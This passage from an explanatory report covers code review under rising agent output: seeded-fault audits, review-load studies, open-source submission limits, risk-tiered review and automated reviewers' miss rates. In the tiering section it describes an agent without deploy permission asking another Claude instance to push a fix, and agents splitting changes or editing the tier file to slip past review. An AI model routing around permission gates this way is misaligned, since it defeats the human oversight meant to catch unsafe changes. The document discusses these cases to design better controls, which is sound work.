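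Staff should know beforehand that seeded faults exist, though not when they will appear. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew about theirs. Knowing may make reviewers more careful than usual, which would make the measured detection rate a little too high. But reviewers would lose trust in the auditor if the seeding were secret. If the seeding continues all year, the extra care is a benefit, because reviewers who expect an occasional fault have a reason to keep looking. Teams shouldn't send seeded faults to an outside project without its permission, because its volunteers haven't agreed to be tested.

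The auditor also has to define a catch in advance. A reviewer who rejects the payment change because of a variable name hasn't caught the double charge. A reviewer who rejects everything would stop every seeded error but be useless. Hofer and Schwaninger found that screeners differed greatly in how readily they raised an alarm, and warned that the share of threats found is a poor measure of skill by itself. For checked baggage, the system they studied also showed harmless bags, so false alarms could be counted. In code review, a second person can reread a sample of rejected changes and judge whether each objection was right.

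After each decision, the auditor tells the reviewer what the fault was. When reviewers miss a fault, the shop should first look for problems in the workflow. If six people overlook the same kind of late response, the shop probably needs a test for it, or a link to the provider's documentation in every payment change. Either would be faster than retraining those six people and would also help other reviewers.

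### What 18 out of 30 means

Suppose reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeded faults. Their catch rate in the test is 60%, but with other reviewers on other days the same 30 faults might have produced 15 or 21. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a method that, over many such tests, produces a range containing the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson method suits small samples:

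```text
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the share caught (0.6), n is the number of faults (30), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 42% to 75%.

| Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31% to 83% |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50% to 69% |

Thirty seeds are enough to refute a claim that reviewers catch nine faults in ten, but too few to prove a modest improvement. If reviewers catch 22 of 30 in the next quarter, the rise from 60% to 73% could easily be chance. The interval also assumes that the seeds resemble the faults agents make, and no formula can correct it if the seeds are too easy to catch.

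Individual scores are much less reliable. With ten reviewers and three seeded errors each, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 60% will miss all three about 6% of the time. If all ten have that catch rate, there is a 48% chance that at least one scores zero, and a manager who punished that person would be punishing bad luck.

Research on airport screeners shows how many tests a fair individual score can need. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects true differences in ability. Buser and colleagues found that reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is acceptable as a first indication, took about 100 images per screener when the images were hard enough. They recommend at least 0.8 when scores have consequences for a person, and reaching that level took 214 images on average. Screeners needed more images as more of them came close to a perfect score, because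 easy images no longer separated them. At three seeds a quarter, Joel would need more than eight years to reach 100. Code review may require a different number, but no ordinary team will run nearly enough tests to reach it.

### A one-page audit plan for a team of ten

This plan covers one quarter, in which ten people review about 600 changes. The auditor comes from outside the team.

| When | What happens |
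|---|---|
| Week 1 | Mira announces the audit in writing. She promises that individual results will stay with the auditor and won't affect anyone's pay or position. |
| Weeks 1 and 2 | The auditor calculates the six repository measures for the previous quarter, separately for agents' and people's changes, and reads the 20 oddest approvals, such as very large changes approved within minutes. |
| Week 2 | The auditor prepares 30 seeds: 10 based on faults that reviewers once caught, 10 on faults that escaped, and 10 omissions. At least six concern documentation. A colleague from another team checks them all, and the team tests the merge block. |
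| Weeks 3 to 11 | Each reviewer receives three seeds at random times and hears the result within a day. Anyone may dispute a seed. |
| Weeks 3 to 11 | Twice a week, the auditor asks someone to explain a change they approved the week before. |
| Week 12 | A second person rereads 20 rejected changes to look for false alarms. The auditor reports the team's catch rate with its interval, and groups the misses by cause. |
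| Week 13 | The team chooses no more than two changes to its workflow. |

At twenty minutes per seed, the test takes each reviewer an hour. Preparing the seeds could take the auditor a week.

Mira should decide before week 3 how she will respond to a bad result, since it is easy to explain one away afterwards. She might decide to require a second reader for every payment change until the next audit if reviewers miss half of the seeds in payment files. Perhaps eight such seeds would be limited evidence for that decision, but a second reader for one quarter is a small burden compared with many double charges.

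## What happens to review when proposals multiply

Having a second person read every payment change takes time, and Mira has to find that time while the agent produces more proposals each month. The average time available for each proposal is the total minutes reviewers have in a day divided by the number of proposals that arrive that day.

Suppose a company larger than the shop has eight reviewers who can each spend two and a half hours a day on review, and 30 proposals arrive daily. The company then gives everyone a coding agent, and it soon has 3.1 times as many proposals and 1.5 times as many reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports these ratios from measurements at a real company.

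```text
Before:   8 reviewers × 150 minutes ÷ 30 proposals = 40 minutes each
After:   12 reviewers × 150 minutes ÷ 93 proposals = 19 minutes each
```

This illustrative example probably understates the problem because it assumes that proposals stay the same size. At the real company, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. At those sizes, a reviewer's time per changed line would fall from 69 seconds to 19. Keeping the original 40 minutes per proposal would take 25 reviewers.

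If the company can't find 25, it has four choices left.

| Choice | What happens to the 93 proposals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Let the queue grow | People finish 45 a day at 40 minutes each, and 48 are left over | After ten working days, a new proposal has 480 ahead of it and waits almost eleven more |
| Read less | All 93 get 19 minutes | Reviewers miss the faults that take longer to find |
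| Send work elsewhere | People read 45, and automated reviewers, tests or nobody check the other 48 | The company relies on checks whose error rate it may not know |
| Admit fewer | Authors submit only 45 | Some useful changes never arrive |

Most real organisations combine these, and some slide into a combination without anyone having chosen it.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. It gave He and colleagues its internal records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

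The engineers reached that point in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. He et al. don't attribute the whole increase to AI. Their main estimate, based on comparing each developer with their own earlier months and with colleagues in the same month, was a gain of about 1.5 times.

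Review changed much more than the target showed.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive review (at least one written comment by a person) | About 39% | About 21% |
| Only silent approval | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

Silent approvals stayed at 50% of pull requests, but there were 310 pull requests at the end for every 100 at the start. On a rough calculation, silent approvals rose from 50 to about 150, and pull requests that no other person reviewed rose from 11 to 99. Substantive reviews also rose, from 39 to about 65, roughly in proportion to the number of reviewers.

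The median reviewer gave about three reviews with comments a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of close attention, and the extra proposals got whatever was left. Some of the silent approvals may have followed careful reading, but a reviewer who approves twice as many changes, each larger, needs far more hours to read them as closely as before.

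The loss of review was general, and He and colleagues found no sign that people skipped reading AI-written changes while still reading the rest. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the AI label were just as likely to get a human review. After adjustment for size, they also drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

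In 2026, 90% of pull requests that received a substantive human review were finished within about 73 hours, down from a peak of about 114 but still slower than the roughly 63 hours before the surge. Across all pull requests, the same measure rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. It fell because fewer changes waited for substantive human review after the company began to send many of them through AI review and automatic approval, so the drop doesn't show that reviewers had caught up.

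### Did the missing review matter?

If reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, one would expect more problems after merging once they read less. He et al. looked for signs of this and found few. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than to open a new feature there, though He et al. call this comparison coarse.

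One reading is that part of the old review was unnecessary. Half of the company's pull requests were already being approved without comment before the surge, and perhaps many of those reviews had never caught anything. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) gives this reading some support. In popular public repositories, it found that agents' pull requests contained suspicious security patterns no more often than people's did and needed no more follow-up work per line. The paper suggests that agents may write cautious, conventional code, or that people may give them small, well-defined tasks.

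But results in that study varied widely between agents. Compared with human-written pull requests, the odds of a later revert were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst, so a team can't assume the average applies to the agent it uses. The study also compares agents' changes with people's, so it doesn't show what happens to either when nobody reviews them.

The other reading is that the harm exists but hasn't surfaced. Revert counts can stay low when reviewers miss faults, and the tripled volume left more room for missed faults. The company's bug fixes give some reason for concern. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing old faults that nobody had had time for, or new ones that the agents had introduced.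 He and colleagues couldn't tell which without the company's issue tracker.

They also had no records of outages or of how hard the code has become to maintain, and the changes the company labels as AI may tend to be safer ones. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which is fair but does not show that review was unnecessary. The automated reviewers may also have caught problems that people no longer looked for, depending on how good those reviewers are.

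An audit could separate the two interpretations better than more months of revert counts. The company could plant harmless faults both in changes that people read and in changes that take the automatic route, then compare the catch rates. Even if the rates are equal, the company may have a good deal of working code that no employee can explain if nobody but the author looked at a third of the changes and an agent wrote most of those.

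The company studied was enthusiastic about AI, spent freely on it and had many new repositories, so its experience may not apply elsewhere. In repositories created before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance, so reviewers of older code may see a smaller increase in proposals. He et al. regard the productivity gain as an upper bound on what other companies should expect. The loss of review should not be treated as an upper bound, because a company with fewer spare reviewers could easily fare worse.

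### Firms where the queue grew instead

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard economists, studied many more companies and found a different response. Their working paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, updated on 14 November 2026, covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. It compares firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in when they adopted them. Woodruff (2026) summarises the updated version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

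| After a firm adopted coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Wait until a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Total time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Completed tasks in the firm's tracker | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

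If these estimates are comparable, review labour grew about as much as the number of lines. The typical firm moved people from writing to reviewing, and attention per line stayed roughly the same. Changes waited longer, but reviewers commented on them more. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, and he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. His correction is sound for these firms. It doesn't conflict with the findings of He and colleagues, because the firms were under such different pressure. A firm with a third more pull requests can ask some of its programmers to review for an extra hour. At the company with the doubling target, volume tripled, and the chief technology officer was counting merges. Somewhere between those two cases, firms may well stop reassigning people and start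 skipping reviews, but neither study shows where.

The findings also call for caution because the firms all use analytics software from Jellyfish, which supplied the data and calls the economists its collaborators. Firms that pay to measure their engineering may be more disciplined than most. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and its figures are still changing. Press reports in October described an earlier version with data to March 2026. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) reported that review had lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days, a rise of 49%. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives the same percentage for the rise in time from submission to merge. In that earlier version, pull requests had risen by only 23%, and the share in which reviewers demanded changes had nearly doubled.

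Woodruff sees the slower queue as good news because it means reviewers are catching faults and sending work back. The increase in requests for changes fits this explanation. But a longer wait for review to start is only congestion, since leaving a change unread doesn't make it safer. The gap between code written and tasks completed could also come from testing, or from managers who take too long to decide what to build.

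A firm also cannot shorten the queue just by hiring. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. A new employee can start reviewing at once, but it takes months to learn the code well enough to notice, for example, that the refund code shares the payment client's retry limit.

A long queue also creates pressure to clear it. Chen and Stratton's model projects that software output will grow by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. A five-year projection is unlikely to be accurate to the decimal place, but a finance director may see the difference as output lost to careful review. Woodruff points out that a firm can shorten approval times by making smaller changes and writing better tests, or by letting software approve more, and that a chart of approval times doesn't show which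 it did.

Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that the median wait for a first review at Assembled, a software company, rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted agents. Wang, a co-founder, then had an automated reviewer built to approve low-risk changes. Wang calls the early results promising, though this is the company's account of its own tool.

Vendors report even longer waits. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, LinearB found in data on 2.7 million pull requests that agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. In the best-performing organisations, 79% of agents' changes merged within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In the weaker organisations, only 37% of agents' changes merged in that time. LinearB sells a product for managing agents' changes, so it benefits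 if the problem looks large. Still, a queue can easily lead to a figure like the last one, because a reviewer who keeps choosing human colleagues' changes first can leave an agent's change unmerged without ever deciding to reject it or recording a reason.

Public projects show the opposite pattern. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month they observed. This is probably because the developer who started the agent often merges its work without waiting for another reviewer. Waiting time depends on who has to approve a change as well as how much there is to read.

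### Why three times the code is not three times the software

A company can finish only as much work as its reviewers have time to check, even if every proposal is good. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the extra code gets by combining public GitHub activity from more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers who now appear not to use AI may be using it privately.

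The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from completion in the editor to agents that work alone.

| Stage | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. To explain why the increase shrank, Demirer and colleagues model each stage as a combination of what arrives from the previous stage and the human work done in that stage. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and extra ones of a single kind are useless. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is low enough that extra output from one stage does little to make up for a shortage of human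 work in the next.

A simplified version for a single stage shows what that number implies. Let X be the amount of code arriving and H the human work, both set to 1 at the start, and give them equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 produces an exponent of (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3:

```text
output = (½ × X⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)
```

| Code arriving | Human work | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.24 |
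| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the code raises output by about a fifth, and after that even unlimited code adds almost nothing. This example assumes equal weights, and the real model has several stages in a row, but output has a ceiling with any weights as long as the elasticity is below one.

Besides review, the human work in the model includes deciding what to release, testing it and supporting users, so the drop from 2.8 to 1.3 doesn't measure the effect of review alone. Some commits may also have gone into experiments that developers never meant to release. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use. Across four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use, so some of the changes that nobody had time to review may not have been worth making.

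If Mira's reviewers are already fully occupied, adding another agent mostly lengthens the review queue. She would get more finished work by spending an hour making proposals easier to check.

### Projects that cannot hire reviewers

A company that runs short of reviewers can reassign people, and Mira can tell Hanna to submit less. An open-source project run by volunteers can do neither, because its contributors are often strangers and its reviewers donate their time.

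Baltes and colleagues, whose work Rahman and colleagues summarise, describe this as a problem of the commons. In a shared pasture, each farmer gains by adding a cow, but all the farmers share the loss of grass, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is bare. In code review, the shared resource is the maintainers' attention. A contributor who has an agent write a patch saves an evening and may gain some reputation, but a maintainer, not the contributor or the agent's vendor, spends the hour it takes to find out whether the patch is any good.

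The comparison with a shared pasture is useful because it shows how review time can run out without anyone behaving badly. A hundred people can each send one well-meant patch and still use up the reviewers' time for the month. The comparison also suggests remedies, since communities that manage shared land or fisheries successfully tend to limit who may use them and how much. It fits less well in one respect, because a bad patch only uses up review time, but a good one can also improve the project, and its author may later review for others.

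Baltes and colleagues also analysed 1,154 posts about low-quality AI content on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, and found that friction in review was one of three main themes. However, people who post about a problem are not a representative sample of those who might have it. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou counted pull requests instead. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports their finding that, among repositories with at least 100 stars and some agent activity, the median one received one or two agent pull requests between May and July 2025, so only a few projects were receiving large numbers of them.

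Projects that received many agent pull requests did not gain reviewers to handle them. A single developer handled each of 78.9% of the 25,264 agent pull requests, from reading to merging. Small teams that received more than 30 in three months still mostly relied on one reviewer. The volume has grown since then. GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month by June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes, and Rust's maintainers counted 1,281 open pull requests in their project.

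A small number of people may create much of the review load. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* finds that in open-source AI research projects, pull requests with traces of AI use were less likely to be reviewed than others, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. This would happen if most people's AI-assisted changes were reviewed as usual, while a few contributors submitted more than anyone could read.

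Some projects review certain kinds of changes less often than others. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects that merge some pull requests without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their refactorings and 25% of their bug fixes. For people's changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every kind. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that projects judge the risk of each change. If so, their judgment about tests is questionable, because a test that can't fail will make the next faulty change look safe.

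### Limits on who may submit

Writing a patch used to take enough effort to keep most careless ones away. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, argue that agents have removed this natural barrier. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents about the future of pull requests and found that the response organisations most often reported adopting was to restrict who may submit. These restrictions vary widely in how much they exclude.

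| Limit | Example | Who can still get a change in |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on open pull requests | GitHub lets maintainers set one for users without write access, and exempt people they trust | Anyone, a few changes at a time |
| Vouching | Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people no maintainer has vouched for | Anyone who can first persuade a maintainer |
| Maintainers only | Ladybird, a web browser, accepts code only from its maintainers | Nobody from outside |
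| No outside code | OpenAI's repository for its Codex agent | Nobody from outside |

GitHub also lets a project turn off pull requests entirely. OpenAI says it refuses outside code because writing it is now "comparatively straightforward with the help of Codex itself". This is reasonable for a company with paid staff. If a stranger's patch takes as long to check as one the staff could generate themselves, the patch adds little, and the stranger's description of the problem may be more useful.

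Two developers have suggested that outsiders submit instructions for an agent instead of code. Maintainers would refine the instructions and generate the change themselves. They would know what the agent had been asked to do but would still have to review what it wrote. Treude and Baltes found no project that reported working this way.

The case for tight limits is strongest where maintainers are close to giving up, since a project that loses its only reviewer can't use any contributions. Open submission can also be less welcoming than it looks, because a newcomer may wait two months among a thousand open proposals. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which pull requests stalled or were abandoned partly because no maintainer responded.

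Projects find their future reviewers among their contributors. Treude and Baltes cite earlier research in which project owners judged newcomers by their visible activity and gave some of them the right to merge changes. A project that stops accepting outside contributions saves hours of review this year but may have fewer maintainers to share the work in three years. Requiring newcomers to have someone vouch for them is less restrictive, but it favours people who already know someone in the project or are confident enough to ask.

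Some evidence suggests that occasional contributors are already losing out. Rahman and colleagues also report a study by Afroz and colleagues, who followed 294 repositories over time, held interviews and surveyed 229 open-source practitioners. The merge rate for people who contribute only once was 18.18% lower than the researchers estimate it would otherwise have been. The merge rate alone doesn't show whether this hurt the projects. They lost nothing if the missing merges were careless patches from people who would never have returned, but a good deal if maintainers had become too tired or suspicious to help beginners fix promising patches.

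The loss will also be hard to measure later. Treude and Baltes note that when a project turns off pull requests, it drops out of the datasets researchers use to study contributors. They plan to compare projects that restricted submissions with similar ones that didn't, and to look for newcomers who found another way to contribute.

Until someone has done that, a cap seems the better first step for most projects. A limit of one or two open pull requests per outsider would barely affect newcomers, because few of them start by opening three. It mainly restricts people who point an agent at every open issue. It doesn't help when a hundred strangers submit one patch each, and a determined person can open more accounts, so a popular project may also need vouching.

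A project can also decide in advance how much of its review time newcomers should get. Suppose two volunteers each have three hours a week for review. At 40 minutes a proposal, they can read nine. They could reserve two of those nine places for first-time contributors and cap open proposals at 18. Everyone would then wait about two weeks on average, because the average wait is the number of open proposals divided by the number finished each week. The two reserved places would take 80 minutes a week. If neither volunteer is willing to spend that time on newcomers' proposals, the project should say on its front page that it is closed to new contributors, so that beginners don't spend an evening on a change that nobody will review.

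## Dividing the work between people, automated reviewers and tests

Two volunteers who can read nine proposals a week have to choose which nine to read, and Mira faces the same choice with Joel's time at the shop. If every change gets an equal share of his time, a spelling correction takes minutes away from a payment change. She can use his hours better by deciding in advance which changes a person must read, which a person reads only occasionally, and which can merge after automated checks alone.

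### Scoring a change

Mira could ask four questions about each change: how much harm it could do, how hard it would be to reverse, how easily the tests could miss a fault in it, and how new this kind of change is to the team. In this invented scheme, she would score each answer 0, 1 or 2, with 2 the most worrying.

| Change | Harm | Reversal | Tests | Newness | Total | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
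| Remove a function that nothing uses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Automatic acceptance |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the "About us" page | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | Automatic acceptance |
| Update the package that formats dates | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Sampled review |
| Add a sort order to the product list | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Sampled review |
| Rewrite the manual's passage on slow payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | Mandatory review by Nadia |
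| Raise the retry limit and add payment keys | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | Mandatory review by Joel |

A change that scores 0 to 2 merges once the tests pass and an automated reviewer has found no serious problems. Changes that score 3 or 4 merge under the same conditions, but a person reads a random one in five of them. A code owner must approve any change that scores 5 or more before it merges.

The passage in the manual scores nearly as high as the payment code, but a team that gives all documentation the lightest check would let it through.

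A low total can hide a serious risk. The shop may have a well-tested, familiar script that deletes old customer records every night. A change to it would score only 4, even though a mistake could permanently destroy data. Mira should therefore send every change that scores 2 for harm to a code owner, whatever its total.

Sampling gives her some evidence for moving a kind of change to another tier. If 100 changes a month fall into the middle tier, people read 20 of them. If 14% of the changes were faulty, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that all 20 were sound, so a single month without finding a fault is weak evidence. If people find no faults in 60 changes over three months, the same reasoning puts the upper limit on the fault rate at about 5%, provided that they would have noticed every fault.

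### How a change ends up in the wrong tier

Mira should set the tiers, because she also controls the reviewers' time. Code owners should be able to raise the tier of their own files but not lower it, and anyone with a target for the number of merges should need someone else's agreement to lower a tier. Meta leaves more to its organisations, each of which can set its own risk threshold for automatic acceptance (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*). One organisation has relaxed the threshold for bots' changes so much that the risk score no longer blocks any of them, and it relies on an AI model to assess each change instead.

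An agent may label a pull request "documentation" because most of the changed lines are in the manual, so a program should assign the tier from the files in the diff. That alone won't distinguish a harmless edit to the manual from Nadia's passage, so pages about money or security need their own entry on the list. Meta's automated reviewer treats documentation updates as one sign of a safe change, which would be a poor rule for the shop's manual.

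Splitting a change causes a different problem. Reviewers like small proposals, so the agent might put the new retry limit in one pull request and the payment keys in another. The first looks trivial because it changes only one number. If it merges on Monday and the keys follow on Thursday, the shop allows more retries for three days with no protection against double charges. The remedy is to give all pull requests from one task the highest tier that any of them gets, and to merge them in a safe order.

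Changes to the file that lists the tiers also belong in the mandatory tier, or an agent could alter it while doing another task. Changes to the tests for payment code belong there too, because those tests help determine how much checking a change gets. Someone should read a few automatically accepted changes each month, since otherwise nobody would discover that the rules had sorted them wrongly.

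An agent may even get around the tiers. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, describes an agent that investigated failures but had no permission to deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, it messaged another Claude instance that could write code and asked it to push the fix. A human review gate caught this. Clinton concluded that a team should limit what an agent can reach, including other agents, and not rely on the instructions it is given.

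On GitHub, a bot's approval can count towards the required number, so the mandatory tier also needs the right settings. Anthropic advises teams to require a code owner's approval, give every file an owner, make sure each owner is a person, and keep the owners' passwords away from agents.

### How an automated reviewer works

The simplest automated reviewer sends a diff to a language model with instructions to look for faults, and posts the response as comments. Newer ones also search the repository, run commands and check their own findings. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a product, introduced in March 2026, that starts several agents on each pull request. The agents look for bugs in parallel, try to rule out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

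An automated reviewer can compare a change with the team's saved plans as well as the old code. In an example from Anthropic's guidance, an insurer's new web page requests data every time it redraws. The team's plan, saved in the repository, requires the page to store the data because the older system behind it can handle only 50 requests a second. The diff looks reasonable by itself, so a person who opened only the diff would have no way to know that it conflicts with the plan.

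Anthropic reports that 54% of its own pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16% before it used the automated review tool. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect. In one case, it flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and neither measures the share of bugs it catches. The 1% also depends on engineers marking bad findings rather than ignoring them. Clinton later claimed that Anthropic's automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is closer to what a buyer needs to know, but it is still the company's own estimate, made in hindsight.

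When the tool launched, it did not approve pull requests, and Anthropic called approval a human decision. By August, Clinton was describing automated approvals for some of the company's code. Anthropic's internal process is different from the product, but a team that adopted the tool because it left approval to a person should check the tool's current settings.

### Missed faults and false alarms

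Tests from outside Anthropic have produced less favorable results. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested three Claude models in November for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* Two of the three researchers work at Trust My Bot, whose software has an AI model review every push, so they had no obvious interest in a bad result.

The study used 90 patches that agents had written for real past problems in Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed the ordinary tests of a well-known benchmark, but stronger tests and a check of each label showed that 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each reviewing model was given the problem report, the repository and the patch. It could write and run its own tests but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before it answers.

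| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | At medium effort | At high effort | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 6% to 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 6% to 20% |

More effort helped, but every model at every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The researchers calculated that if 16.7% of incoming patches are wrong, 83.3% of merged patches would be correct without a reviewer, and 90.9% with Opus reviewing at medium effort. That is a useful gain for less than ten cents a review, but about one merged patch in eleven would still be wrong.

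The true miss rate may be lower. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the problem report may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks, so a reviewer who accepted them was perhaps right. Only six of the 55 clearly broke a stated requirement. The evaluation covers a single project, and only the Opus part followed a preregistered plan.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced known bugs in open-source Python projects to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave 174 of those pull requests to nine automated reviewers. The best two found about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial product, found 8.1%, although the AI models that graded its comments rated 78% of them useful. A team that judged the product by whether its comments made sense would have greatly overrated it.

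Some of the models in that comparison, such as GPT-5.2, are well behind today's best, but the bugs should have been easier than average to find because the researchers had used a model to remove those that a reviewer couldn't infer from the code. The better systems caught nearly half of the most severe bugs. Three experts who graded some of the same comments often disagreed, so small differences between products mean little.

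False alarms use up the time that the tool is supposed to save. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined how developers responded to CodeRabbit, a commercial reviewer. The tool focused on functional defects (43.3%) far more than human reviewers usually do, but 35.8% of the issues it raised were false positives, far above Anthropic's 1%. The products and counting methods differ, since researchers who read developers' replies will find complaints that nobody registered by clicking a button.

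### When the person and the tool miss the same faults

Suppose a human reviewer catches 60 of every 100 faults and an automated reviewer catches 50. The number of faults both miss depends on how many of the same faults they catch, and on whether the human reads as carefully once they have the tool.

| Situation | Joel catches | Tool catches | Caught by both | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joel alone | 60 | – | – | 40 |
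| Independent catches | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Tool catches only what Joel would | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Joel relaxes, independent catches | 30 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| Joel relaxes, and the tool catches everything he would | 30 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

If the catches are independent, the tool finds half of the 40 faults that Joel misses, which leaves 20. In the last row, Joel adds nothing, and the shop misses 50 faults instead of the original 40. Neither problem alone is enough to cause that increase. If the catches overlap completely but Joel stays careful, the tool only wastes money. If the catches are independent, Joel's own catches could fall to 20 before the pair did worse than he originally did alone.

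In practice, reviewers are unlikely to catch faults independently of one another, because some faults are hard for everyone to spot. Two AI systems may have even more in common. When Shen and colleagues had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it gave the same verdict on all 20, so asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. In a follow-up check, all three Claude models also accepted two further wrong patches at every effort setting.

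Memory may be one cause. Given only the problem report, Opus could reproduce 67% of the changed lines that appeared in the official repairs but not in the report, presumably because it had seen them in training. Reviews that relied on such memory accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% for the other reviews. This doesn't prove that memory misled the model, because harder patches may have prompted more recall. But if an agent and its reviewer have learned the same usual solution, neither is likely to notice when it doesn't fit.

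The shop can measure the overlap by giving the tool the same 30 seeded faults. If reviewers catch 18 and the tool catches 15, and their results are independent, about 9 faults should be caught by both and 6 by neither. If 14 are caught by both, 11 are caught by neither. To reduce the overlap, Mira could choose a reviewing model from a different company than the agent's. Joel could write down his own findings before he opens the tool's comments, which would also show whether he had started to rely on them.

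### What large firms now do

Anthropic is one of several companies that have published how they divide the work. According to Clinton, Claude writes about 80% of the code that Anthropic merges, and the company sorts its code by risk. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, Claude can review and merge changes, but the company logs the reasons for every approval and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. A new automated reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments until staff trust it. Staff also try to get malicious changes past it.

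Fung (2026), who directs engineering for the team that builds Claude Code, describes the team's division of labour in *Running an AI-native engineering org*. Claude handles style, tests and ordinary bugs. Fung wants lawyers involved in legal risk, and specialists to review code that is security-sensitive or separates trusted from untrusted parts of a system. Product managers and designers judge whether a feature is any good. She expects the balance to change with each new model.

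A team at Google Cloud attaches an AI-written guide to every pull request, summarizing the change, what it might break and how risky it is. Boonstra (2026) says in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* that this helps reviewers focus. The guide could also lead them to overlook problems, as inaccurate explanations did in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. Reviewers in distant time zones may approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids a 12-hour wait but means that final approval depends only on the test results.

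Meta has published the most detail. Its system, RADAR, applies three checks to changes from coding agents.

1. Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting law, and anything from a source that Meta hasn't approved.
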